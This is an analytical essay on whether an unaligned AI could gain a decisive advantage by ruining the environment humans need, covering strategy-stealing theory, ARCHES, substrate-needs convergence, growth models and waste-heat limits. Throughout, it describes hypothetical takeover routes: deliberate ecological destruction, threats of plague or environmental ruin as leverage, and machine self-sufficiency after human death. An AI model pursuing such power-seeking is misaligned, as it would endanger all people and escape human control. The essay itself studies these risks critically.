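# Habitat asymmetry: whether AI systems gain an edge by destroying the environment humans need

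## The claim and the terms it rests on

Habitat asymmetry is the difference between humans, who need a living biosphere, and AI systems, which may be able to run without one. People need breathable air, a narrow band of temperatures, clean water and the ecosystems that supply their food, while computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts. In a contest for power, an AI system that gives no weight to human survival might gain an advantage by letting industry ruin the environment, or by ruining it on purpose.

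In a hypothetical case, two groups compete for influence over the future. Each owns mines, factories, power stations and data centres, and their AI systems are about equally skilled. One group includes people, and the other consists only of machines. If the air becomes dangerous to breathe over a few decades, the group with people has to build filters, sealed housing and indoor farms and keep them running, because a breakdown would kill people. The machine group may have to fit better dust filters to its cooling plant. The first group therefore has fewer resources left for competing.

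Unaligned AI here means an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users do not share, and in particular one that gives no weight to human survival. Aligned actors are the people who want humans to survive and the AI systems that work for them. The claim is that habitat asymmetry could give unaligned AI a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that rivals can no longer stop it or catch up.

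### The strategy-stealing assumption

The claim that AI systems gain an edge by destroying the environment humans need would, if true, contradict an assumption that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. "Stealing" here just means copying. Christiano supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the assumption holds, one might hope that humans end up with at least 99% of the universe's resources, in expectation, to use as they like.

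Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later how to use it, as with money. If an unaligned AI gets rich by trading, an aligned AI can make the same trades and pay the proceeds into a different account, without anyone deciding in advance what the money is for. This flexibility matters to Christiano because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. As an example of influence that is not flexible, he imagines a parliament with obscure rules, where certain manoeuvres favour one set of values and supporters of other values have no equivalent to copy.

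The 99% figure comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, a short set of theorems about how much power a coalition can guarantee itself. In a unit-sum game, every player picks an action and receives a share of a fixed prize. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric if shares depend only on the actions and not on who takes them, so two players who swap actions also swap shares.

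Suppose one player in a hundred is on the AI's side and the rest form a human coalition. The coalition splits into 99 groups, each the size of the AI's side, and each group independently copies the AI's policy. By symmetry, every group has the same expected share *s* as the AI's side. The hundred equal shares add up to 1, so *s* = 1/100 and the coalition's expected share is 99/100. The guarantee is weaker when the coalition doesn't divide evenly into groups the size of its opposition. For example, a coalition with 60% of the players contains only one full group the size of its 40% opposition, so the proof guarantees it only half the prize.

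The coalition has to know its opponent's policy to copy it. A harder problem, which Taylor concedes, is that the best way to gather resources in the real world depends on facts such as one's location. The strategy to copy is therefore a way of turning one's own circumstances into resources, and it is not obvious how to infer that from an opponent's behaviour.

Habitat asymmetry challenges the symmetry condition. Humans can also poison a river, but they can't gain the same advantage from it, because the poisoned river hurts them and may not harm AI systems.

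Christiano thinks the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth to serve as a default, and most of his essay lists eleven ways it could fail. In the comments, Wei Dai objected that the word "assumption" made a research goal sound like a proposition. Christiano answered that he meant a premise to adopt for the sake of argument, as in "under a strategy-stealing assumption, this AI would result in an OK outcome".

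The failure he considers most important is that people may learn to build smart AI without learning to build aligned AI. They would then have no capable AI of their own with which to copy their rivals' strategies, and would probably lose even on a healthy planet. Habitat asymmetry therefore matters most when aligned actors do have good AI and differ from their rivals mainly in needing a biosphere.

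### Human fragility

The fourth item on the list is what Christiano calls human fragility. Aligned AI systems may have to keep people alive, both because people prefer being alive and because they may have to survive to work out what they really want and tell their AI systems what to do.

The second reason is less obvious. An AI built to make paperclips carries a complete description of its goal in its own software, but "do what this human wants" is a simple description of a goal only while the human is there to consult. Christiano regards this as the fundamental long-term problem. It follows from the flexibility that made the 99% attractive, because leaving a decision until later requires someone to be there to make it.

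In his account, the paperclip AI could gain an advantage over humans by threatening to release an engineered plague or by destroying the natural ecosystems they rely on. He adds in a parenthesis that the asymmetry may also run the other way. Values implemented in machines depend on a lot of complex infrastructure, which may be more or less of a liability than humans' dependence on ecosystems.

That is nearly all of the original statement. It contains no mechanism, no timescale and no estimate of which side has the worse liability. Its author did not find the problem alarming. He thinks that storing people for later revival would work as a last resort but will almost certainly be unnecessary, and that a large majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad. The passage is best read as a conjecture that needs evidence from outside game theory.

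The plague in his example is also a somewhat different subject, because a disease can kill people and leave the air, rivers and forests as they were. Habitat asymmetry concerns damage to surroundings that people need and machines may not.

### Side effect, intention and threat

Side-effect destruction is unintended harm to the environment from industry run without regard for it. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) builds a game-theoretic model of whether humans and AI will go on benefiting each other, and observes that people can lose badly without a war if an AI outbids them for land, energy and materials. He also cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that most people might keep well-paid jobs even when AI is better at everything, with one exception. If energy converts into computing, starving humans to make more AI could be profitable.

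Heat is the clearest physical example. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as waste heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. Any chosen limit on warming therefore implies a heat ceiling, the total power that can be released on Earth before warming passes that limit. An industry that keeps increasing the power it releases will reach the ceiling whether or not anyone intends harm.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, notes in her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence* (2026) that a growing population of AI systems would probably itself have to adapt to heating or pollution from its own industry.

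Deliberate destruction is harm done to the environment in order to weaken or kill those who depend on it. When the damage is a side effect, as with a polluting factory, the owner gets something useful from the activity that causes it. A campaign to poison the oceans uses up resources, produces only damage, and reveals the attacker's hostility to everyone who might respond. But an attacker can look for the way to do the most harm with the fewest resources, which a factory owner has no reason to do, and doesn't need to wait for industry to grow to planetary size. An AI might also decline to fit an inexpensive filter partly because its rivals suffer more from the smoke, and that damage is deliberate to the extent that the rivals' suffering is a reason for it.

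Threatening to destroy the environment can win concessions even if the environment stays intact. Christiano discusses such bargaining as a separate failure of strategy-stealing. In his example, a 1% minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an even split, and the other 99% cannot copy the threat.

### Killing, helping and deciding

Three questions are easy to run together here. Would the destruction kill people? Would it help the destroyer? Would that help be decisive?

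Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's industry and makes the outdoor air unbreathable, killing nearly everyone. If it relied on human technicians to keep its power stations and chip factories going, it soon stops working too and gains nothing. If it has enough robots to manage without technicians, it survives, but still with only 1% of industry. The AI systems that worked for the people who died don't need air either. If they also have robots, they may still be running the other 99%, with instructions from a few survivors in shelters to shut down the unaligned AI.

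Whether people die depends on how bad the damage gets, how fast it arrives and what they have built by then. The shelters in the example would need closed life support, a sealed system that recycles air, water and food. The destroyer can gain even if nobody dies, because aligned actors may have to pay for filters and shelters every year while their rival invests the same amount in growth.

Whether the destroyer gains depends first on machine self-sufficiency, meaning that AI systems can run, repair and reproduce their hardware without human labour. Cotra's test is whether the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The test covers chips, chip factories, mines, the power supply and the robots that maintain all of it. AIs that killed everyone before reaching this point, she writes, "would be taking themselves down with us". *The Coevolution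 and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) similarly concludes that a sufficiently autonomous AI population can keep expanding as humans decline, while one that depends entirely on human maintainers is limited by their survival.

Nobody knows how far off AI self-sufficiency is. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree by decades. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

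Mohseni's model shows what dependence is worth in numbers. Let the total stock of resources be 1 and let humans receive a share *x* of it. The AI's output towards its own goal is

*G*(*x*) = κ(1 − *x*) if *x* is at least *x̄*, and *G*(*x*) = θκ(1 − *x*) if it is less.

κ is the AI's capability, or its output per unit of resources. The threshold *x̄* is the share needed to keep human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. θ is the AI's independence from humans, which runs from 0 (fully dependent) to 1 (fully independent).

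If *x̄* is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, an AI that leaves humans their tenth produces 0.9κ. If it takes everything and its independence, θ, is 0.3, it produces 0.3κ, so getting rid of people reduces its output by two thirds. At full independence it produces κ, a gain of about 11%. The break-even point is θ = 1 − *x̄*, or 0.9 here. Below that, even an AI with no concern for humans does better by keeping them supplied. The calculation also favors destruction by assuming that the AI inherits the human share undamaged. Resources that it has to poison or burn to dislodge people may be worth less to it afterwards.

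An AI that doesn't depend on people loses less by killing them, but its independence doesn't give it a reason to kill them. Mohseni keeps the two apart by giving his model separate terms for what humans and the AI each lose from conflict. If an AI can get what it wants without taking anything humans have, then humans lose nothing when cooperation ends, and he accepts that such an AI could leave them alone. His pessimism depends on the further assumption that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that it always has a use for the land, energy and materials humans hold. This may well be right for some AI systems, but he says openly that it could be false. An AI that expects retaliation against its data centres also has to subtract the expected losses from whatever it hopes to gain by destruction.

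Even a real gain can fall far short of a decisive one, depending heavily on the starting shares. If the AI starts with Christiano's 1% and aligned actors with 99%, and environmental ruin destroys half of what the aligned actors have and nothing the AI has, the AI then holds 1 part in 50.5, or about 2%. To draw level, it would have to destroy 98/99 of what its opponents own. An AI that started with 40% would draw level once its opponents had lost a third.

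## The theoretical argument for an advantage, and its gaps

Written out in full, Christiano's remark about human fragility becomes a short argument:

1. A strategy that ruins the human habitat is open only to groups that can do without that habitat.
2. Such a strategy makes the group using it grow faster, or makes its rivals weaker.
3. So with equal resources, a group that can do without the habitat ends up with more influence than a group that can't.

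The conclusion gives a direction and no size. The gap in influence could be a fraction of a percent or nearly everything.

### Who can use the strategy

As with the poisoned river, "open only to" has to mean that only some groups benefit overall. Moderate damage doesn't meet that condition, because a country that burns coal can also get richer while some of the smoke drifts over its neighbours. An unaligned AI that burns coal has no edge over that country. Humans can't copy a strategy and still benefit once protecting people from the damage costs more than the dirty method saves. An AI indifferent to people can go past that point, at least until heat or corrosive air starts to damage its own machines.

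The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), lists the need to protect "the frail biological humans" among several ways strategy-stealing could fail. He also separates labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a security guard for their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what they value. In a world with capable, aligned AI, machines can do nearly all the work for both aligned and unaligned actors, and foul air needn't slow those machines much. Aligned actors still need more resources, because the people they value need breathable air. That extra burden is probably a lot smaller than it would be if people also had to work outdoors.

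Carlsmith also contrasts arms races with "locusts", imagined agents that want to consume resources as fast as possible and for no further purpose. In an arms race, both sides would rather have fewer weapons, so a binding agreement helps both. Locusts would not agree to slow down, because that would defeat their only goal. Habitat ruin could resemble either case, and the remedy depends on which. If pollution eventually clogs the AI's own cooling plant, both sides lose and have a reason to agree on limits. If only people lose, limits leave the AI worse off, so aligned actors have to compensate it or force it to comply.

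### What the strategy gains

A group indifferent to environmental damage saves whatever its rivals spend on filters, safer sites and leaving forests standing. The growth argument depends almost entirely on this saving, which neither Christiano nor Carlsmith quantifies.

Ruining the environment could also give a group an advantage by weakening its rivals, though this depends partly on the number of competitors. Suppose two groups each have 50 units of industry, and one ruins the environment, losing 10 units itself while its rival loses 20. The destroyer's share of total industry rises from 50% to 57% (40 units against 30), but it has lost a fifth of what it owned. It benefits if the remaining industry will determine who controls some much larger prize later, but is worse off if it just wanted the industry.

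If there is also a third group, perhaps another set of machines, with 50 units that the damage doesn't touch, the destroyer has a third of the total both before (50 of 150) and after (40 of 120). The third group's share rises from 33% to 42% without it doing anything. With several machine groups, each would prefer that another one did the poisoning.

Taylor's proof, the source of Christiano's 99% figure, doesn't cover cases like these because it assumes a prize of fixed size, and destruction makes the prize smaller.

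"Equal resources" also assumes that the AI systems on both sides serve their owners equally well. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a way to measure this in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020). His measure ranks all the actions open to an AI by how well they serve some goal. If the AI does as well as a random pick from the best 1/1,024 of them, it has log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of optimisation power for that goal. Hubinger calls an AI system, or the procedure that trains it, compatible with strategy-stealing if this number barely varies across the goals people might want to give it. His example of a failure is an AI that tries to do whatever Google's chief executive asks but is much better at making money for Google than at making the world better. The executive might give it a lot of power because it makes money, at the expense of his other values.

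The measure is designed to correct for how hard a goal is. "Grow as fast as possible" and "grow as fast as possible without suffocating anyone" could both score 10 bits, and an AI pursuing the second might still grow more slowly. So an AI can pass Hubinger's test perfectly and leave habitat asymmetry unchanged. An AI that fails the test probably makes matters worse, since quarterly earnings are easier to measure than the health of a forest. In that case, the aligned actors' own AI might cause some of the environmental damage.

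### The Human Fragility Argument

The best-known general argument that powerful AI would make the Earth uninhabitable comes from Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long survey of research directions. It rests on a term of their own. An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat in a way that meets two conditions:

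- The effects are at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if all of them suddenly agreed to try. Merely changing what form it takes doesn't count as stopping it.

A prepotent AI needn't be generally smarter than people. Critch and Krueger name several abilities that might be enough, among them outperforming the world's scientists and engineers, copying itself faster than civilisation can respond, and persuading nations to hand over their resources. They compare the copying case to a virus, which only has to get past the immune system and can kill a large animal as a side effect of using its cells for material.

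Critch and Krueger then list what people need from their surroundings: oxygen, liquid water, the absence of many compounds that are harmful to breathe or drink, tolerable radiation, air pressure and temperature, and a supply of complex digestible food. A large enough change in any of these would be fatal. Machines, by contrast, already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars. This comparison slightly overstates the machines' advantage, because a Mars rover is a single device that a whole industry on Earth built and launched, and nobody has shown that such an industry could run on Mars. Critch and Krueger also acknowledge that people survive in space for months with the help of machines.

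The argument is that most possible future states of the Earth are unsurvivable for humans, so deploying a prepotent AI without any effort to make it safe is likely to bring about one of them. It also holds that more coordinated effort would reduce the risk. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrarily generated prepotent AI to an arbitrarily generated planet, which would almost certainly kill anyone who stepped onto it.

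Part of the case is that an unsurvivable Earth could come about in many ways, even if each is unlikely. If each of the seven listed conditions had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. That figure assumes independence, but an AI whose makers had taught it to protect the oxygen would probably have learned to protect the water too. If the conditions always held or failed together, the chance would be 10%.

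A bigger problem with the step from "most states" to "likely" is that counting possible outcomes gives a probability only if something picks among them more or less at random. Most random mixtures of chemicals would be bad to eat, but people can safely eat food from a bakery because bakers don't choose ingredients at random. Critch and Krueger acknowledge this, describing the danger as a question about the distribution from which the AI is drawn and saying that this distribution depends on how much work people put into safety. Their conclusion about an arbitrary AI could be right but tell us little about an AI that people built on purpose, trained on human writing and tested for years.

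An indifferent AI would start from the present Earth, which is survivable, and every change would take energy and effort. An AI with no use for the nitrogen in the air has no reason to remove it. Growing industry, however, keeps taking more land and releasing more heat, so it might reach the heat ceiling more reliably than a random process would. A physical mechanism of this kind would support the conclusion much better than a count of possible states.

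Critch and Krueger leave open how much care would be enough. They cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", that complex and tightly connected systems should be expected to fail catastrophically, but also research on organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades without incident. Decades of safe operation are encouraging, but a prepotent AI would have to stay safe indefinitely.

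The Human Fragility Argument also has trouble establishing an advantage because a prepotent AI is unstoppable by definition, so it has already won before it damages the environment. Critch and Krueger argue that such an AI's power leads to environmental ruin, but habitat asymmetry requires showing that environmental damage can help an AI gain power. An AI just short of prepotence might gain power this way if the damage weakened people enough that they could no longer stop it. Whether this could happen depends on the size of the damage and the strength of the response, and the number of possible Earths that humans couldn't survive doesn't settle it.

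The environment could also be destroyed without any contest. Critch and Krueger ask the reader to imagine that ten years from now half of all people can think a thousand times faster. If the industries that sped up most happened to be polluting ones, they could rapidly destroy the environment, even though everyone involved is human and nobody wants that outcome.

### Substrate needs

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, defend a stronger claim, that ruin follows from what machines are made of. They call this theory substrate-needs convergence. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, evolutionary pressure would push artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task) towards expanding itself, and over the long term this would make the Earth uninhabitable for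 biological life. The theory applies to fully self-sustaining machine populations. Its defenders hold that safe AGI is impossible in principle, so the only protection is not to build it.

In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen argues in three steps that AGI would necessarily cause the extinction of all humans. First, no control method can constrain most of the effects that an AGI's interacting parts have on their environment. Second, some of those effects feed back and help maintain or copy the hardware that caused them, in loops that the system's internal checks can't fully correct. Third, the conditions that artificial parts need to exist are toxic to organic life.

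As an invented example of this feedback, suppose one design of cooling plant happens to dry out the air around it, and dry air slows corrosion. Data centres with that design last longer and get copied more often, and after many generations the region is a desert. No system planned this, so checking the systems' plans would not have revealed the problem.

If this is right, the drift would affect machines working for people as well as machines working against them. Habitat asymmetry would then give an unaligned AI no special edge over an aligned one, and people would lose out to both. The title of Will Petillo's summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, states this worry well. He wrote it with Ellen's help and without endorsing the argument.

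The obvious objection is that a very capable AI would notice the desert. A commenter on *What if alignment is not enough* argued that creating and maintaining protections takes intelligence, so control should get easier as AI improves. The commenter said the rest of the argument depends on assuming that such an AI fails to keep its own systems in check. A reply in the same discussion separated the claim that some control problems will exist from the claim that they will be large enough to start a process of accumulation. The first claim is easy to accept, but the argument depends on the second, which needs some estimate of how fast errors build up and how fast an AI can fix them.

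Selection also needs variation. Genes mutate, but error-correcting codes can make software copying errors as rare as an engineer wants. Variation can still arise in other ways, since identical programs can run on hardware that wears differently in different places.

The claim that mach

ines need conditions toxic to humans also has a gap. Industrial processes often need extreme conditions only in a small space. Steelmaking, for example, requires temperatures that would kill a person at once, but steelworkers can work nearby safely because the heat is contained in the furnace. For such conditions to extend across the whole planet, the processes would have to leak badly or spread until they covered it.

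*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* describes a version of the argument with a hypothetical barrier between the machine world and the organic one. The barrier would have to be perfect forever, because even a momentary pinhole would let a new machine "species" through to consume all carbon-based life. To maintain the barrier, humans would also have to keep offering the AGI something of economic value.

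If the risk of a breach stays constant, any barrier eventually fails. At 1% per century, the chance of lasting a thousand centuries without a breach is about 1 in 23,000. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every century as the barrier improves, the total risk over all future time is less than 2%. The pinhole version also depends on nobody being able to repair a breach once something is through, which is its least plausible assumption if the barrier's keepers are themselves highly capable AI systems.

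Landry and Ellen may have found a real hazard in large populations of self-maintaining machines, but their case for impossibility is much weaker. It also gives no timescale, which matters most in a contest between aligned and unaligned actors, because a drift that takes a million years would give no one a decisive advantage this century.

### A growth model with two groups

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the rate. An indifferent minority starts with 1% of the world's industry and doubles it every 12 months. The majority starts with 99% and doubles every *D* months, where *D* is larger because the majority spends some of its effort on protecting the habitat. After *t* years the minority has 2^*t* units and the majority has 99 × 2^(12*t*/*D*). The two are equal when

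*t* = log₂ 99 ÷ (1 − 12/*D*) ≈ 6.63 ÷ (1 − 12/*D*).

The expression in brackets is the fraction by which care for the habitat cuts the majority's growth rate.

| Majority's doubling time | Cut in growth rate | Minority reaches 10% | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 months | 4% | 86 years | 166 years |
| 13 months | 8% | 45 years | 86 years |
| 15 months | 20% | 17 years | 33 years |
| 18 months | 33% | 10 years | 20 years |
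| 24 months | 50% | 7 years | 13 years |

These economies grow very fast. At 3% growth a year, an economy takes about 23 years to double. If the minority grew at that pace, all the times in the table would lengthen in proportion, and an 8% cut would take about 2,000 years to produce parity.

The calculation has a serious omission: it sets no physical limit on growth. In the 13-month case, the minority's industry has to grow by a factor of about 9 × 10²⁵ before it catches up, which no industry on Earth will ever do. Even the 18-month case needs growth by a factor of 970,000. If all growth instead stops when total industry reaches a thousand times its starting size (a round number chosen for illustration), it stops after about 14 years in the 18-month case, with the minority at 22%, and after 11 years in the 13-month case, with the minority at less than 2%.

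A low ceiling therefore helps whoever starts ahead, provided the majority keeps what it has. If the minority later builds in space, the contest can continue there, although the majority would no longer have to protect a biosphere around its factories.

The argument also omits shared damage. Both groups live on one planet, so the majority's restraint protects the habitat only while the minority is small. The minority's unrestrained industry might ruin the air by itself long before the minority caught up. The majority would then have no outdoor habitat left to protect, and could move its people into shelters and stop restraining its factories. At about that point, the difference in growth rates would shrink or disappear.

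The majority must still devote some of its industry to shelters, but the amount depends mostly on the number of people and hardly at all on the number of factories. Suppose both groups' industry doubles every 12 months, and the majority also spends a fixed amount on shelters each year, equal to 10% of the world's starting industry. That amount is huge at first but trivial a few years later, because the majority's industry has multiplied. In the long run, the majority ends up where it would have been if it had started with about 85 units and spent nothing on shelters. The minority's share rises from 1% to just under 1.2% and stays there.

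A fixed yearly demand on resources can still be fatal if it comes too early. If it took more than roughly 69% of the world's starting industry per year, it would exceed the majority's growth from the beginning, and the majority would shrink. The theoretical case for a decisive advantage therefore requires either that care for people slows growth by a large fraction for decades, or that a sudden demand comes before aligned actors have enough resources to meet it.

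The model also leaves out trade and conflict between the groups. If the minority buys its chips from the majority, the majority partly controls the minority's doubling time. And it would be strange for a majority with 99% of the industry not to fight a rival that was making the air unbreathable.

### Stopping a minority instead of copying it

Christiano has two replies to the worry about human fragility, and both concern what aligned actors could do besides copying. One, made as an aside, is that the asymmetry may favor humans, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure. People lived without electricity for most of their history, but an AI can't run without it. In principle, then, humans could threaten to wreck the power grid and the chip factories and live poorly afterwards, which is a strategy the AI can't copy.

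Threatening to destroy the infrastructure that AI runs on is less useful than it looks if aligned actors also depend on AI. They would need both clean air for their people and working chip factories for their machines. Destroying the infrastructure would disable their own AI systems along with the enemy's, and cut off food and medicine for billions of people who can't go back to subsistence farming. The threat might still deter an unaligned AI, which would have no other way to keep running.

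His stronger reply is that the 99% don't have to imitate the 1%, because they can shut it down. In the 18-month case above, the minority needs ten years to reach a tenth of the world's industry, and until then its opponents have at least nine times as much.

A majority's weight doesn't help if the majority fails to notice the threat or can't agree on a response. An industry large enough to change the atmosphere would be hard to hide, so the majority would have plenty of warning of slow ruin, but much less of a secret project to release something toxic. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a hopeful example of agreement. Countries signed it in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. That was quick for a treaty, but in the 18-month case the minority would hold about a fifth of the world's industry after 14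 years. Their less hopeful example is the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, in which competing firms' trading algorithms interacted in a way that people had not anticipated.

The majority also needs weapons or controls that work. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AI systems defending society have to obey the law while hostile ones can break it. A hostile AI can defeat the entire defence by winning in any one domain sufficient for takeover. The analysis recommends overlapping layers of defence but considers the overall balance uncertain, so the danger may remain even if alignment is technically solved.

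An advantage for defenders would not ensure that the majority prevails, either. If a well-protected data centre is very hard to attack, people's shelters may be safer, but so are the data centres of the AI that made the shelters necessary. To stop an indifferent minority, aligned actors must be able to attack it or prevent it from getting started.

Carlsmith regards constraining the competition as the classic answer when one set of values has a built-in disadvantage. This could mean forbidding certain kinds of AI, or capping how fast anyone's industry and military power may grow. He finds this frightening because whoever enforces such limits needs a great deal of foresight and control, and could use them to impose tyranny or stagnation. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of constraint, at least against values focused only on growth.

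## Physical limits: how much industry Earth can bear before people cannot live there

The growth model in the last section capped total industry at a round number, a thousand times its starting size. The heat ceiling is a better limit, because Earth has to get warmer to radiate more heat into space.

### The energy balance

The astrobiologists Balbi and Lingam (2025) asked in *Waste Heat and Habitability* how long a technological civilisation on any Earth-like planet could keep growing. Their model is only a few lines long and gives the whole planet one average temperature.

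Sunlight reaches Earth at a strength *S* of about 1,361 watts per square metre. The planet intercepts a disc of light but spreads it over a sphere with four times the disc's area, so the average is *S*/4, or 340 W/m². Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect a fraction *A*, the albedo, which is about 0.3. Earth absorbs the rest, *S*(1 − *A*)/4, or 238 W/m².

A surface at absolute temperature *T* radiates σ*T*⁴, where σ is a constant of nature. Greenhouse gases send some of that back down, and τ is the fraction that escapes on balance. With no other source of heat, the planet settles at the temperature *T*₀ where gains equal losses:

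*S*(1 − *A*)/4 = τσ*T*₀⁴

For Earth, *T*₀ is about 288 K, or 15 °C. (A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius.) Now let machines release *Q* watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the whole globe. The temperature rises by Δ*T* until the two sides match again:

*S*(1 − *A*)/4 + *Q* = τσ(*T*₀ + Δ*T*)⁴

Dividing the second equation by the first cancels τ and σ. Taking the fourth root leaves

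Δ*T*/*T*₀ = (1 + 4*Q* / ((1 − *A*)*S*))^(1/4) − 1.

Absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat, so 4% more heat raises it by only about 1%. At 288 K, that is nearly 3 K, which is a lot of warming for anything alive.

Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 20 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts). Spread over the globe, the waste heat from this energy comes to 0.04 W/m². It causes very little of today's warming, since the greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap about 2.7 W/m², nearly 70 times as much. But waste heat is growing; Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, put the total at 12 TW in 1998.

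Here is what the formula gives for larger amounts of heat:

| Warming | Heat release | Total power | Multiple of today | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 K | 10 W/m² | 5,100 TW | 250 | 8.0 |
| 6 K | 20 W/m² | 10,400 TW | 510 | 9.0 |
| 12 K | 42 W/m² | 21,500 TW | 1,060 | 10.0 |
| 42 K | 172 W/m² | 88,000 TW | 4,300 | 12.1 |
| 100 K | 546 W/m² | 279,000 TW | 13,700 | 13.7 |

The 3 K line is a cautious choice of heat ceiling. People could live on such a planet, though many would suffer. Balbi and Lingam take the next three thresholds from other research. Models of how species depend on each other suggest that a rapid warming of 6 K might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide. At 12 K, heat stress would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At 42 K, the planet enters a moist greenhouse state, in which it gradually loses its water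 to space. In the last line, the average temperature is 115 °C and only machines could remain.

The thousandfold limit in the growth model happens to be close to the point where much of the planet becomes too hot for people.

An actor that doesn't care about the habitat can go from the first line of the table to the last, which multiplies its power supply by 54, or a little under six doublings. That is a large gain, but to get more, the actor has to leave Earth. The factor of 54 may be an overestimate, because some of the machines' equipment would fail well below 115 °C.

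The formula counts all energy use as heat, which Balbi and Lingam argue is roughly right for present technology. Even if engineers could cut the heat per unit of energy to a tenth, that would allow only 3.3 more doublings of energy use.

The ceiling applies to the power machines use, not to what they accomplish with it. A hundredfold gain in computing per joule would allow a hundred times as much computing under the same ceiling. Both sides in a contest can use better chips, so this postpones the limit without favouring either.

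An average also doesn't show where the heat is released. If all 5,100 TW came from machines on 1% of the Earth's surface, an area about 30% the size of Russia, the ground there would give off about 1,000 W/m² day and night, which is as strong as the midday sun.

 Australia, for comparison, is half as large again as that area.

Balbi and Lingam find that a civilisation whose energy use grows by 1% a year makes its planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. They count from 1800, when humanity used around 6,000 terawatt-hours a year. Repeating the calculation from that starting point gives about 970 years to 6 K of warming and 1,180 years to the moist greenhouse, so 1,000 years is a round figure. Counted from today, the same thresholds are about 630 and 840 years away. The timescale depends mostly on the growth rate, and an automated industry could grow far faster than 1% a year.

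### What feedbacks do to the ceiling

The factor τ cancelled out of the formula because the model assumes it stays constant as the planet warms. But warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea. Balbi and Lingam therefore treat their warming figures as underestimates.

The formula was checked against climate simulations of heat release in the year 2100. For the continental United States and western Europe, at 1.2 W/m², the formula gives 0.36 K of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. The test is weak because heat released over Europe spreads beyond it.

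Carbon dioxide gives a better estimate of the correction. By the usual estimate, doubling the CO₂ in the air adds about 4 W/m² and eventually warms the planet by about 3 K, whereas the formula predicts only 1.2 K for 4 W/m². If waste heat sets off the same feedbacks, the ceiling on waste heat for 3 K of warming falls from 10 W/m² to about 4 W/m², or 2,000 TW. That is a hundred times today's heat release, and growing industry would reach it a little over one doubling of heat release sooner than it would reach the original ceiling.

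Greenhouse gases use up part of the same allowance. If the limit is 3 K above the pre-industrial temperature, and the gases already in the air account for 2.7 of the 4 W/m², about 1.3 W/m² is left for machines. This comes to some 660 TW, or five doublings from today instead of eight. The calculation ignores pollution particles, which cool the planet somewhat. Removing CO₂ would allow more machines.

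Enough heat from industry could in principle cause a runaway greenhouse. As a planet with oceans warms, water vapour eventually blocks so much radiation that a hotter surface no longer sends more heat into space. Most estimates put the maximum such a planet can radiate near 300 W/m². Earth absorbs 238 W/m² from the Sun, so machines releasing another 60 W/m² or so could in principle push it past the limit, unless thicker clouds reflected more sunlight. The temperature would then keep rising until the oceans had evaporated. Even with an excess of 100 W/m² over the limit, this would take about 2,000 years, but the surface would become very hot long before then.

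The table's last line has Earth radiating 785 W/m², which a planet with oceans couldn't do. An indifferent AI that wanted to avoid a runaway greenhouse effect would have to stop adding industrial heat at about 60 W/m². That is six times the heat allowed by the formula's 3 K ceiling, or between two and three doublings, instead of 54 times.

### Solar power

A reactor releases heat that would otherwise have stayed locked up in its fuel. A solar panel mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. The extra heat is only the part that the planet would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam write it as

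*Q*ₛ = *P* × (*A* − *A*ₛ)/(1 − *A*ₛ),

where *P* is the sunlight the panels capture, averaged over the globe, and *A*ₛ is the fraction the panels themselves reflect. For perfectly black panels *A*ₛ is zero, and the extra heat is 30% of *P*. The 3 K ceiling then allows 34 W/m² of captured sunlight, or about 17,000 TW, instead of 5,100.

Real panels lose much of this advantage. At 20% efficiency, those 17,000 TW of sunlight become 3,400 TW of electricity. A nuclear industry that turned a third of its heat into electricity would produce 1,700 TW for the same warming, so solar allows about twice as much. Wind and hydroelectric power add no heat directly, but they probably could not supply an industry hundreds of times the present size.

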